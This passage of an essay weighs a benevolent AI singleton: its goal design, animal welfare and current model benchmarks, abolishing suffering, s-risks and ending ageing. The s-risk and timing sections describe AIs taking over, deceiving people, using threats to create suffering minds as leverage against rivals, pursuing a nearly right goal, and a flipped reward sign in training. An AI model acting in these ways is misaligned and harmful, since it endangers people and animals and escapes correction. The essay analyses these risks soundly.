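If benevolence doesn't come automatically, the makers of a singleton have to give it a goal. People are often ignorant or confused about what would be good for them, so a goal based on what they say they want could be a bad one. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the machine instead predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then look for wishes on which they converged (LessWrong, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*).

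Suppose one person buys pork because he believes that pigs barely suffer. If he would stop if he learned otherwise, his extrapolated wish is to stop, even though he buys pork now. His neighbour already knows what happens to pigs and doesn't care, so learning more might not change what she wants. How well this goal would protect animals therefore depends on whether people's indifference comes from ignorance or would survive full understanding, a question that also posed a problem for Pearce's argument.

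Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends this goal only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI with a complicated target. The makers would therefore have to get the AI to do what they intend before they could use this goal.

Several writers doubt that people's idealised wishes would converge. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that humanity has no hidden shared goal and that people instead have the detailed morality of their own culture. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. The machine could act only where people agreed, but they might agree on little more than not wanting to die in an AI takeover.

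*Position* (2026) objects instead that a machine following the wishes of idealised people would deceive us if those people approved of some kindly deception. The paper proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no wish could override, since these are useful for almost any goal. This might protect people from some unpleasant surprises, but it would do much less for animals, because an honest, competent and law-abiding company can run a factory farm.

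One could also tell the machine to do whatever is morally right. *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) discusses Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence could understand right and wrong better than we do. This approach avoids choosing whose wishes count, but it isn't clear what the machine should do if there is no moral truth to find. The paper also considers machines that would treat ethics as unfinished work instead of seeking a final answer. This seems safer for a singleton, because nobody else could correct its answer.

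### Whose wishes count

Arbital's version counts only humans who exist now. Animals, future people and digital minds would matter only as much as those humans cared about them.

A practical argument for this restriction is that people can obstruct a project that ignores their wishes, which gives its makers a reason to include them, whereas pigs can't obstruct it. This may well explain what the makers would do, but it doesn't show that they would be right, since babies can't obstruct the project either and hardly anyone would want to ignore them.

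Others have proposed extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings. *Taking into account sentient non-humans in AI*, an online discussion of this idea, includes the objection that sentience has no clear lower limit and that it isn't obvious whether an ant should count as much as a person. Ants outnumber people by more than a million to one, so if ants are sentient, giving every being an equal say would let the wishes of ants outweigh those of humans. It is also hard to say what an ant would want if it knew more and thought faster, since it would no longer be much like an ant.

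Digital minds raise another problem, because if each one had a vote, somebody could win any decision by making enough copies of a program that agreed with them. The singleton might do better to consider every being's welfare without giving every being a vote, as parents do with small children. It would still have to know which beings can feel, and how much.

Leaving animals' interests to human wishes is risky even if those wishes are well informed. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* raises the possibility that some people, on full reflection, would still want parts of nature to stay as they are, with live and unmodified animals. A singleton that respected this wish might protect wild animals from people but leave them to hunger, disease and predators.

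### How current models treat animals

Nobody can test a singleton's values, but researchers have started to measure how much current AI models care about animals, or at least behave as if they do.

Jotautaitė and colleagues tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. They condemned fur much more often than meat, as people in Western countries tend to do. More capable models weren't consistently more critical. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet judged 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements wrong.

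These models could identify an attitude without objecting to it, which fits the orthogonality thesis better than the hope that understanding leads to concern. This is only weak evidence against Pearce, though, because labelling a sentence is very different from knowing what it is like to be a pig.

The same researchers gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had given to people. When the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to rescue, they nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, and favoured humans more strongly than American adults did. But when a human and a chimpanzee were dying of the same disease and had equal mental abilities, the models had no preference, whereas people favoured the human. When the chimpanzee had the greater abilities, five of the seven models chose the chimpanzee.

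The models may therefore care more about mental ability than about species. Jotautaitė and colleagues call this interpretation tentative, partly because the questions drew attention to mental ability. If it is right, it isn't very reassuring for humans, because a superintelligent singleton that valued beings by their intelligence would value itself far above any of us.

A model's actions may also differ from its statements about animals. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents booking outings in 13 scenarios. In one, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville and doesn't mention animals. The model can book a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, or one of five outings that don't exploit animals, such as a flamenco show.

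Across the scenarios, a model choosing at random would avoid exploiting animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models scored between 19% and 40%. A model that books a bullfight does what the customer asked and may delight them, even though the bull dies as a result.

The low scores don't prove indifference. Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made the harmful outing the closest match to the request, so a model that only tried to be relevant would often choose it. They also have no results from human travel agents for comparison.

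When the models were then told that they worked for a company that favours outings which are good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, their scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%. The models may have had some concern for animals that they didn't normally act on, or they may just have been following instructions. Either way, their behaviour depended heavily on what the company said it valued.

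It also seems to reflect which kinds of cruelty people talk about. The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided camel rides in Morocco only 2% of the time. Scores tended to be higher for activities where animal welfare made up a larger share of public discussion. This is far from certain with only 13 scenarios, but it suggests that the models pick up our present concerns and their gaps.

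Training can change how models think about animals. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that steering models to claim consciousness also changed their beliefs about what animals are capable of and made their answers to a social survey more like people's. This suggests that training a model to deny having feelings could also affect its view of animals' minds, though it doesn't show that the models are conscious.

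Developers can also train models directly to care about animals. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) introduces a 26-question test of whether a model can reason compassionately about unfamiliar cases, including fictional species. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the written values used for training require respect for the wellbeing of sentient animals and oppose practices that cause "significant unnecessary suffering". A model that follows these values still has to decide whether people's wish for cheap meat makes an animal's suffering necessary.

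## What a singleton could do about suffering

A singleton that cared about sentient beings would need a way to help them. Pearce offers the most detailed plan in his online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), where he proposes that people use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. Raal, who interviewed him about the plan, writes that Pearce hopes above all for "superhappiness".

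Pearce doesn't think wealth or good government would be enough. In HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project*, the text of talks he gave in 2007, he argues that each person has a partly inherited level of well-being and drifts back to it after good or bad events. He cites studies in which people who became paralysed were about as happy six months later as before. He probably overstates this drift, since later research found lasting falls in well-being after severe disability, but twin studies do support his claim that well-being is partly inherited.

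He therefore wants to raise the baseline level of well-being and keep the ups and downs, which he calls "gradients" of well-being. Suppose someone rates a burned hand at −9, a dull meeting at −2 and a good meal at +4, with zero as neutral. Adding 11 to each rating would turn these into +2, +9 and +15. The burn would still be the worst of the three and the meal the best, so the person could make the same choices without ever feeling bad.

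Pearce considers electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, better drugs and genetic changes. He rejects electrodes for now, because uniform pleasure gives people no reason to respond to anything, including their children. Drugs could make fine adjustments, but he relies mainly on genes. A few people are extremely cheerful all their lives and also energetic and productive, and he would like everyone to be born that way.

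### Genes and drugs for pain and mood

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose condition doctors noticed when she was 66, is probably the person who comes closest to Pearce's ideal. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. After a hand operation that is normally very painful, she took only paracetamol and rated her pain at zero out of ten. Scotch bonnet chillies gave her a "pleasant glow". She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

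The gene *FAAH* produces an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Cameron has a common variant of *FAAH* that weakens this enzyme, and she also lacks about 8,000 letters of DNA in and around a neighbouring gene, *FAAH-OUT*. Habib and colleagues found 70% more anandamide in her blood than in the blood of the people they compared her with. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that removing the same stretch of DNA from one of the two gene copies in human cells reduced *FAAH* activity by about half, so *FAAH-OUT* apparently helps to keep *FAAH* switched on.

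Her condition has drawbacks. She often forgets words mid-sentence, and she has often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh. Researchers can't tell from a single patient how much of her cheerfulness comes from these genes. Her son, who is missing the same stretch of DNA but doesn't have the weak variant, is only partly insensitive to pain.

Attempts to copy the effect with drugs have gone badly. Mikaeili and colleagues report that over 20 years companies had developed many drugs to block the FAAH enzyme, but none had reached clinical use. One caused a lethal brain reaction in a trial, which researchers later traced to its effects on targets other than FAAH.

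The gene *SCN9A* raises similar problems. It codes for Nav1.7, a channel that lets sodium into nerve cells and helps pain-sensing cells fire. People with no working copy feel no pain from birth and often can't smell. *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans* notes that drugs blocking the channel don't seem to reproduce this painlessness. One possible reason is that a missing gene affects the nervous system from before birth, whereas a drug blocks the channel only partly and temporarily. Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification*, warn that inherited painlessness doesn't prove that a drug with the same target will be safe or effective.

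Suzetrigine, a drug that targets a related channel, Nav1.8, has done better. American regulators approved it in 2025 for moderate to severe short-term pain in adults. In a study by its maker, Vertex, 90.9% of 99 plastic-surgery patients needed no opioids during up to two weeks of treatment. The study had no control group, because every patient received the drug, usually along with ordinary painkillers. *Could Suzetrigine Help Patients Avoid Opioid Refills After Knee Replacement?* (Kariyawasam-Chavez, 2026) reports that knee patients on the drug were less likely than earlier patients to need additional opioids, but a comparison with earlier patients is also weak evidence. *Why does therapeutic drug development take so long?* (Berg, 2026) says that suzetrigine seems to be a major breakthrough, but that it is too early to judge its success.

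Medicine in 2026 can relieve some pain after surgery without opioids, but this is very different from raising everyone's normal level of well-being. Mood seems harder to change than pain because it depends on many genes with small effects.

### Replacing animal farming

Pearce proposes to help farmed animals by making animal farms unnecessary. In 2007 he expected meat grown from stem cells to become tastier than conventional meat within a few decades, and potentially cheaper. Singapore allowed the first sales of this cultivated meat in 2020 and the United States followed in 2023, but Italy and several American states have banned it. It hasn't noticeably reduced the number of animals on farms. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* cites figures showing that people killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 onwards, and about 70 billion in 2020.

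The price matters because Pearce assumes only what he calls "weak benevolence". Most shoppers, he says, will choose free-range eggs if they cost a penny more than eggs from caged hens, but sales fall sharply if the difference is 20 pence. He gives no data for this, though it is plausible. If technology makes kindness to animals almost free, even people who care very little about them might choose it, and so might a singleton that cared only slightly.

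### Wild animals and gene drives

Wild animals are far more numerous. Callaghan and colleagues estimated in 2021 that there are about 50 billion wild birds, and Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or nearly 300,000 for every land animal that people slaughter in a year. Many wild animals die very young. If a fish lays a million eggs and the population stays the same size, only about two of her offspring survive to replace their parents. Whether this involves a vast amount of suffering depends heavily on whether ants and newly hatched fish can feel anything.

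Pearce's 2016 BLTC essay *Compassionate Biology* proposes using gene drives to reduce pain in the wild. An animal normally passes each version of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive contains instructions for a molecular tool that cuts the matching chromosome at the same place. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so the animal has two copies and passes the drive to all its offspring.

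Suppose 1% of the copies of a gene in a population contain a perfect drive that does the animals no harm. If the animals mate at random, the share roughly doubles in each of the first few generations, reaches 72% after seven and exceeds 99% after nine. An elephant generation lasts about 25 years, so nine would take more than two centuries, which agrees with Pearce's estimate for elephants. He expects the spread to take two or three decades in small, fast-breeding vertebrates and two or three years in insects.

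Pearce would spread versions of *SCN9A* that lower an animal's sensitivity to pain but leave it able to live normally, rather than versions that eliminate pain. He estimates the cost at about $10,000 per species, or several hundred million dollars for the whole living world. At that price, $700 million would cover about 70,000 species, which is roughly the number of known vertebrate species but a small fraction of the million or so known insect species. The estimate also seems to exclude most of the research, testing and monitoring that he says would be necessary.

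In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London used a gene drive to wipe out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within 11 generations. In a 2019 experiment on mice, the copying worked only in females. These results show that drives can spread a gene in a laboratory, but not that an animal with less pain would do well in the wild. *SCN9A* also affects smell, which many animals need to find food and avoid predators. If the change harmed them even slightly, natural selection would favour animals with a broken drive, and people would have to keep releasing new drives.

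Brian Tomasik argues in Reducing Suffering's *Will gene drives reduce wild animal suffering* that lowering all animals' sensitivity to pain would dramatically change ecosystems. Less pain also wouldn't prevent hunger or fear, so Pearce would add contraception to keep populations stable without starvation, and would alter predators or feed them cultivated meat.

### Which parts would need a world authority

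Medicine doesn't need a singleton, because one country can approve a painkiller while others wait to see how well it works. Cultivated meat can spread through ordinary shops if people like it and can afford it. A singleton could ban factory farms everywhere at once, which would stop companies from moving them to countries with weaker laws, but many countries could make great progress without one.

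Wild ecosystems are different because animals and gene drives cross borders. A government that disliked Pearce's plan could release a competing drive, or one that altered the target gene in advance so that the planned drive couldn't copy itself. Pearce thinks even a skilled hobbyist could build a gene drive. So somebody would need the power to approve releases and stop unauthorised ones worldwide. An agency with power over gene drives alone wouldn't be a singleton, just as an agency for nuclear technology alone wouldn't have been.

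The case for a world authority seems strongest when it comes to rules on creating new minds. If digital minds can suffer, a single data centre outside the rules could run huge numbers of them, because copying them would take few resources. A law that covered 99% of the world's computing power might leave most of the suffering in the remaining 1%. DiGiovanni also points out that once people or machines have settled distant stars, the distances could make agreement very hard. Any rules would probably have to be in place before the settlers left.

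### Objections to abolishing suffering

**Pain warns of injury.** Mckenzie and colleagues describe 35 patients whose inherited painlessness is caused by a different gene, *NTRK1*. They had 358 operations between them, about ten each, largely because they kept injuring themselves without noticing. Pearce answers that a small drop in well-being could give the same warning as agony, or that a device could detect the danger instead. This works in principle, but pain also makes a warning hard to ignore, and Cameron's burns suggest that her milder signals often fail. The objection is strong against removing pain but weaker against reducing it, since some people with unusually low sensitivity live normal lives.

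**People may refuse.** Pearce expects most parents to choose happy children if they can, but he also expects millions to leave their children's genes to chance. A singleton could overrule them, though forcing treatment on people would also cause misery and would be very hard to undo if the treatment turned out to be harmful. Offering it for free seems much safer, but the children still couldn't consent to being born with either set of genes.

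**Happiness isn't all that matters.** In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while floating in a tank. Many people wouldn't plug in, which suggests they want to do things and know real people, not just feel as if they did. Part of their reluctance may be a dislike of change. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they had been living in such a machine all along, nearly half said they would stay.

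Pearce's plan mostly avoids Nozick's objection, because people with greater well-being would still live in the real world. They could even keep their tastes, such as a preference for Mozart over Beethoven. But a singleton might not choose this version. Pearce's main practical argument against electrodes is that people in constant bliss wouldn't raise children or look after themselves. A singleton could do both for them, so it would need some other reason not to put everyone in the tank.

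**One objection is that nobody should remake nature.** Faunalytics' *Wild Animal Suffering* says the main argument against intervening is that people know too little. In MIT Media Lab's *Gene drive should be a nonprofit technology*, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene drives thinks the drives could prevent animal suffering, but he holds himself morally responsible for the consequences and says people must use such tools wisely, if at all. Pearce proposes small trials with animals that can't spread the change, and a second drive in reserve to reverse the first. These are sensible precautions, though a second drive wouldn't bring back a species that had already died out.

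A superintelligence would know much more about ecosystems than we do, so the argument that we know too little to intervene would be somewhat weaker. Others would object to the plan even if it worked well, because they value wildness for its own sake. Pearce replies that nobody would leave a drowning toddler in a pond out of humility, and that many animals can suffer as much as a toddler. This seems right about individual animals in distress, but redesigning whole species is a much larger step.

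**The simplest way to end suffering is to end life.** The philosopher Karl Popper had suggested that governments should try to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If only reducing suffering matters, the ruler ought to use it.

A human ruler would have good practical reasons not to try, because a failed attempt would cause terrible suffering. These reasons would be much weaker for a singleton that could be sure of success. Pearce wants to keep animals alive and make them happy, and he lists phasing them out as a separate option that he doesn't defend. But his plan would have no advantage for a machine told only to minimise suffering if extinction were faster and more certain.

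Telling the machine to maximise happiness instead wouldn't solve the problem. The philosopher Simon Knutsson has pointed out that such a machine might kill everyone and replace them with happier beings. Any goal that only adds up experiences seems to have this weakness. A safer goal would also protect the lives and choices of existing beings, but it would be more complicated and harder to get exactly right.

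### How the same power could multiply suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that tries to prevent extreme suffering, studies suffering risks, or s-risks. DiGiovanni, writing for the organisation, defines these as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Sotala and Gloor note that a superintelligent AI could either prevent such risks or cause them.

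A singleton could cause vast suffering through indifference alone. Nobody invented factory farming to hurt animals, yet it may account for a large share of all the suffering there has ever been. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* argues that a superintelligent AI would by default be indifferent to our well-being. Such an AI might run sentient programs as workers, or simulate the evolution of animals in great detail to answer a scientific question. A civilisation might also take farms or wildlife to other planets. If it settled one in every thousand stars in our galaxy, and farmed as many animals at each star as we do on Earth, it would slaughter about 200 million times as many as we do now.

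In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Tomasik argues that spreading into space is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, even if human values guide the process. He doesn't try to stop this expansion, because many people care deeply about humanity's future in space. He would let them pursue it in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering.

Conflict could lead powerful agents to cause suffering on purpose. An AI could threaten to create millions of suffering minds unless a rival gave in, much as a hostage-taker threatens people the other side cares about. The threat would work best against a compassionate rival. If the rival refused, the AI might carry out the threat to make its next one more believable. DiGiovanni adds that cruel or vengeful people might gain control of advanced technology, and that competition could give some AIs vengeful motives,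 as evolution did with humans.

The third danger is a goal that is nearly benevolent, which could be worse than one that is completely wrong. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have little reason to fill the universe with feeling beings, although it might create some as tools. A machine whose goal was to promote conscious life, but which had no proper concept of suffering, might create trillions of miserable minds and count them as a success.

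A small mistake can also reverse a goal. In 2019, OpenAI reported that an error in its code had flipped the sign of the reward in one training run. The language model still wrote fluent English, but it learned to produce the sexually explicit text that OpenAI had told its raters to mark lowest. The staff were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. They could throw that model away, which nobody could do with a singleton.

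DiGiovanni concludes that aligning AI with human intentions is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks, since people may intend cruelty and many misaligned machines would have no use for suffering. He considers the worst cases much less likely than human extinction, but thinks they deserve attention because they would be so bad and so few people work on them. People who don't share Popper's priorities can agree, since almost every moral view counts extreme suffering as a great evil.

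### Whether one ruler or several would be worse

The danger of conflict is the best reason to prefer a singleton, because a singleton has no serious rivals to threaten it. A singleton could also stop unwanted competition. Tomasik describes Bostrom's worry that competition might favour agents that give up fun, leisure and relationships to work and expand more efficiently, which Bostrom thought only a singleton could prevent. Tomasik agrees but adds that a singleton might not preserve human values either.

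The best reason to prefer several powers to a singleton is that one power's mistake or cruelty wouldn't affect the whole world. Tomasik's bargain over space also depends on both sides having something to offer. People who cared about suffering could trade with several competing powers, but a singleton that already controlled everything wouldn't need to make concessions. DiGiovanni worries that the first AI able to defeat its competitors could lock in its values.

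In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Tomasik expects many parts of society to adapt together as AI gradually improves, although he doesn't rule out one project racing ahead. He leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* reports that Tomasik gives a 52% probability that AI under human control would cause less. This estimate doesn't distinguish a singleton from a world with several powers, since humans could be in control in either case.

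Whether a singleton would reduce expected suffering depends largely on how likely the very worst outcomes are. Suppose a world with several powers would contain 10 units of suffering, a good singleton would reduce this to zero, and a bad one would raise it to 1,000. A singleton would then reduce suffering on average only if the chance of a bad one was below 1%. But if a world with several powers also had a 5% chance of a war that caused 1,000 units, that threshold would rise to about 6%. These numbers are invented, and there is very little evidence about the real ones. DiGiovanni's most useful suggestions are therefore those that would help whether or not a singleton emerges, such as designing AI systems that are less prone to destructive conflict and less likely to end up with a nearly right goal.

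## What a singleton could do about ageing

People who hope that a benevolent singleton would end suffering often hope that it would end ageing too. Ageing is easier to measure, because it appears in death records as a risk of dying that rises with age. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed in 1825 that this risk grows exponentially over much of adult life, as Kirkwood recounts in *Deciphering death* (2015):

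yearly risk of death at age x = a × e^(bx)

For American men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives a as about 0.000058 and b as about 0.085. The risk of death doubles every ln 2 / b years, or about eight years. The recorded risk rises more slowly after age 80, but *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes at least part of this slowdown to faulty records.

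If a person's yearly risk of death stopped rising with age, their mean remaining life in years would be one divided by that risk. The first row below uses a typical figure for healthy young adults in rich countries, and the other rows come from the formula.

| Age | Yearly risk of death | Mean remaining life if the risk stayed there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 | 0.07% | 1,400 years |
| 40 | 0.17% | 575 years |
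| 60 | 0.95% | 105 years |
| 80 | 5.2% | 19 years |

People with a young adult's risk of death would still die, mostly from accidents and other causes that have little to do with age. About half would die within 990 years.

Curing diseases without slowing ageing would achieve much less. Halving the death rate at every age would give everyone the risk of a person eight years younger, which would add at most about eight years of life. Even a 90% cut would add at most about 27 years, because the risk would still double about every eight years.

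### Longevity escape velocity

People alive today could live for centuries without a complete cure, as long as each new treatment kept them alive until the next. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey popularised this idea in 2004 under the name "escape velocity". Someone reaches longevity escape velocity when their remaining life expectancy grows each year instead of shrinking.

Under the formula, a person's risk of death rises by about 9% with each year of age, so medicine would have to lower the death rate at every age by about 8% a year just to cancel the increase. Sustaining that would mean halving death rates every eight years. An 80-year-old whose risk merely stopped rising would have only 19 years left on average, so old people would need faster progress to gain centuries.

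### The case for a rapid cure

The best-known forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He imagines millions of AI systems analysing data, designing experiments, directing laboratory robots and inventing new methods.

Amodei's main argument is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include gene editing with CRISPR and the mRNA technology used in COVID vaccines. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or slow experiments. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He therefore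 thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a similar forecast for technology as a whole, which they call "a century in a decade". Total research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while the thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as the thinking done by people. Once AI systems do about as much thinking as people, total research effort would grow far faster. But they expect drug development to accelerate less than mathematics or computer science, because it needs slow and expensive experiments.

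A century of progress in a decade might not be enough for escape velocity. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. If death rates from all causes fell that fast for a century, they would end up 87% lower at every age. If the same progress took ten years, death rates would fall by about 18% a year, more than twice the speed required. Someone who was 70 at the start would reach 80 with the same risk of death as a 56-year-old today. But if progress then returned to 2% a year, they would start ageing again, only slightly more slowly than people do now.

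Amodei expects the human lifespan to double to about 150, after which most people alive today might reach escape velocity, though he says biology may not allow it. He notes that life expectancy also nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but this is weak support, as he partly concedes, because much of that gain came from preventing child deaths. His better evidence is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50% and some turtles live for 200 years. This suggests that biology has no general limit near the present human lifespan, but it doesn't show that anyone can raise ours within a decade.

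### What thinking cannot speed up

Cells take time to divide, and animal experiments can take months. Learning what a drug does to people over five years requires following people for five years. The table below shows how these delays could affect the timeline for one treatment. The durations are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the middle column assumes that AI does all the planning, design and analysis instantly.

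| Step | Today | No thinking time | No thinking time, and a reliable test of ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing the drug | 4 years | 0 | 0 |
| Tests in cells and animals | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| First safety trial in people | 1.5 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Trial to find the right dose | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Large trial of the effect on ageing | 6 years | 5 years | 1 year |
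| Regulatory review | 1 year | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16.5 years | 9 years | 5 years |

In the middle column, unlimited intelligence makes the process less than twice as fast. AI could test a thousand treatments side by side, but each test would still take nine years, and a second generation of treatments that depended on the results of the first would take nine more.

The large trial is slow because people age slowly. Suppose a drug halves the speed of ageing, so that the risk of death doubles every 16 years instead of every eight. If people start taking it at 70, their death rate will be only about 4% lower than other people's after one year, but 35% lower after ten. Even a trial with a million people might not detect the difference in deaths during the first year.

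Researchers could get results sooner from a biomarker, such as a blood test that measures how fast someone is ageing. Amodei thinks this may be the most important thing the field needs. The test would have to stay accurate for drugs designed to improve its results, since a drug might change the blood without slowing ageing. Checking this for a new kind of drug could still take years of waiting for people to fall ill or die.

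Rejuvenation would be much easier to demonstrate. If a treatment lowered 70-year-olds' risk of death to that of 50-year-olds, then in a one-year trial with 1,500 people in each group, there would be about 6 deaths in the treated group and 34 in the control group. Amodei similarly argues that trials in general are often slow because most drugs barely work. Regulators approved the first COVID vaccines within about nine months, and he thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year. A one-year trial wouldn't show whether the treatment caused cancer ten years later, but many 80-year-olds might reasonably accept that risk.

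### Where the research stood in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, nobody had shown that a drug slows ageing in people. Gkioni and colleagues reported in *Nature Aging* that year that a combination of the immunosuppressant rapamycin and the cancer drug trametinib lengthened the lives of mice by about 30%. The human evidence for rapamycin is much weaker. In the PEARL trial, also published in 2025, healthy older adults took one of two low weekly doses or a placebo for 48 weeks. The drug didn't significantly reduce the fat around their internal organs, the trial's main measure, although women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue.

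A proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin, known as TAME, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and count deaths and new cases of age-related disease. Its organisers had been seeking enough money for about a decade. A singleton could fund the trial immediately, but it would still take six years.

In January 2026, American regulators allowed Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming, which uses a few genes to try to return old cells to a younger state. The trial is for people with optic nerve diseases, so it can show whether the method is safe and perhaps whether it improves sight, but not whether it makes people live longer.

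AI has already shortened the design of some drugs. Insilico Medicine used it to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and says it had a candidate drug after about 18 months. Results from the first trial large enough to suggest whether the drug works appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, more than four years later, so most of the time went into the steps after design, which better thinking shortens least. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 people on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on a placebo. This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny and the drug still needs larger trials.

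### The dragon and the cost of delay

The philosophical case for hurrying to end ageing is older than today's AI. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, Bostrom (2002) imagines a dragon that eventually demands 100,000 people every day. The king builds a railway to deliver them, and his adviser on morality argues that being eaten gives human life its dignity. When engineers finally kill the dragon with a missile, the king's first regret is that they didn't start years earlier.

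The dragon in Bostrom's fable stands for ageing. Bostrom concludes that people have compelling moral reasons to get rid of ageing, and that they fail to see how bad it is only because they are used to it. He wants to add years of health, not years of sickness. At about 70 deaths a minute, if a cure came one year later, more people would die than live in Canada.

The fable also contains an argument for caution. A week before the planned launch, the scientists tell the king that the missile is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years, during which 146 million people would die. The king orders another week of checks. By these figures, the delay is worthwhile if the checks reduce the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point.

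Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI, where a failure might leave nobody to try again. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People now have about 40 more years to live on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If it has a probability x of killing everyone, developing it immediately increases life expectancy when:

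(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on how many years the cure is assumed to add. If superintelligence extended remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death now (1/40), m₁ the risk after success (1/1,400), p the initial risk of catastrophe, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The best waiting time is then:

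t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. By then about 21% of the people alive at the start have died of ordinary causes. Catastrophe kills another 15% on average, leaving 64% alive, compared with 50% if the launch is immediate. Expected remaining life rises from 700 years to about 910. If the launch were delayed further, ordinary causes would kill more people than the extra safety would save.

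In Bostrom's model, if the risk fell by only 1% a year, it would be best to launch at once, because too many people would die before waiting reduced the risk much. If the risk fell by half each year, it would be best to wait 3.9 years. He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours developing it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full use.

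### Objections to the calculation

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might come later, and if those lives matter, a 19% risk seems far too high. Waiting another ten years in the same example would reduce it to 6.5%. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be best for future generations. His result is therefore one consideration among several, as he says. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

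The comparison with surgery also raises the problem of consent. A patient accepts a risk to their own life, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would be risking everyone's. People would disagree about when to launch, even if they all cared only about living longer. Under the formula, with the same risk of catastrophe and the same safety progress, someone with eight years left should launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years. An ageing head of a company or country might therefore accept a gamble that most younger people would reject. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* found that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk.

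Many people also wouldn't want to bet their lives on gaining more than a thousand years. Bostrom admits that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. When he adjusts the model so that each extra year is worth less than the last, the optimal wait generally becomes moderately longer.

Another worry is that rulers would no longer die of old age. A dictator who kept a young adult's risk of death would have a 93% chance of surviving another century, unless somebody killed him. Death can end a dictatorship, as in Spain, which became a democracy only after Franco died in 1975. Losing that limit is a serious drawback, but letting everyone age is a terrible way to get rid of a few tyrants. Elections and term limits can remove leaders without killing anyone. They would have to be in place before the treatment arrived, since a ruler who expected to live for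 a thousand years would have even more to lose by giving up power.

### Whether this needs a singleton

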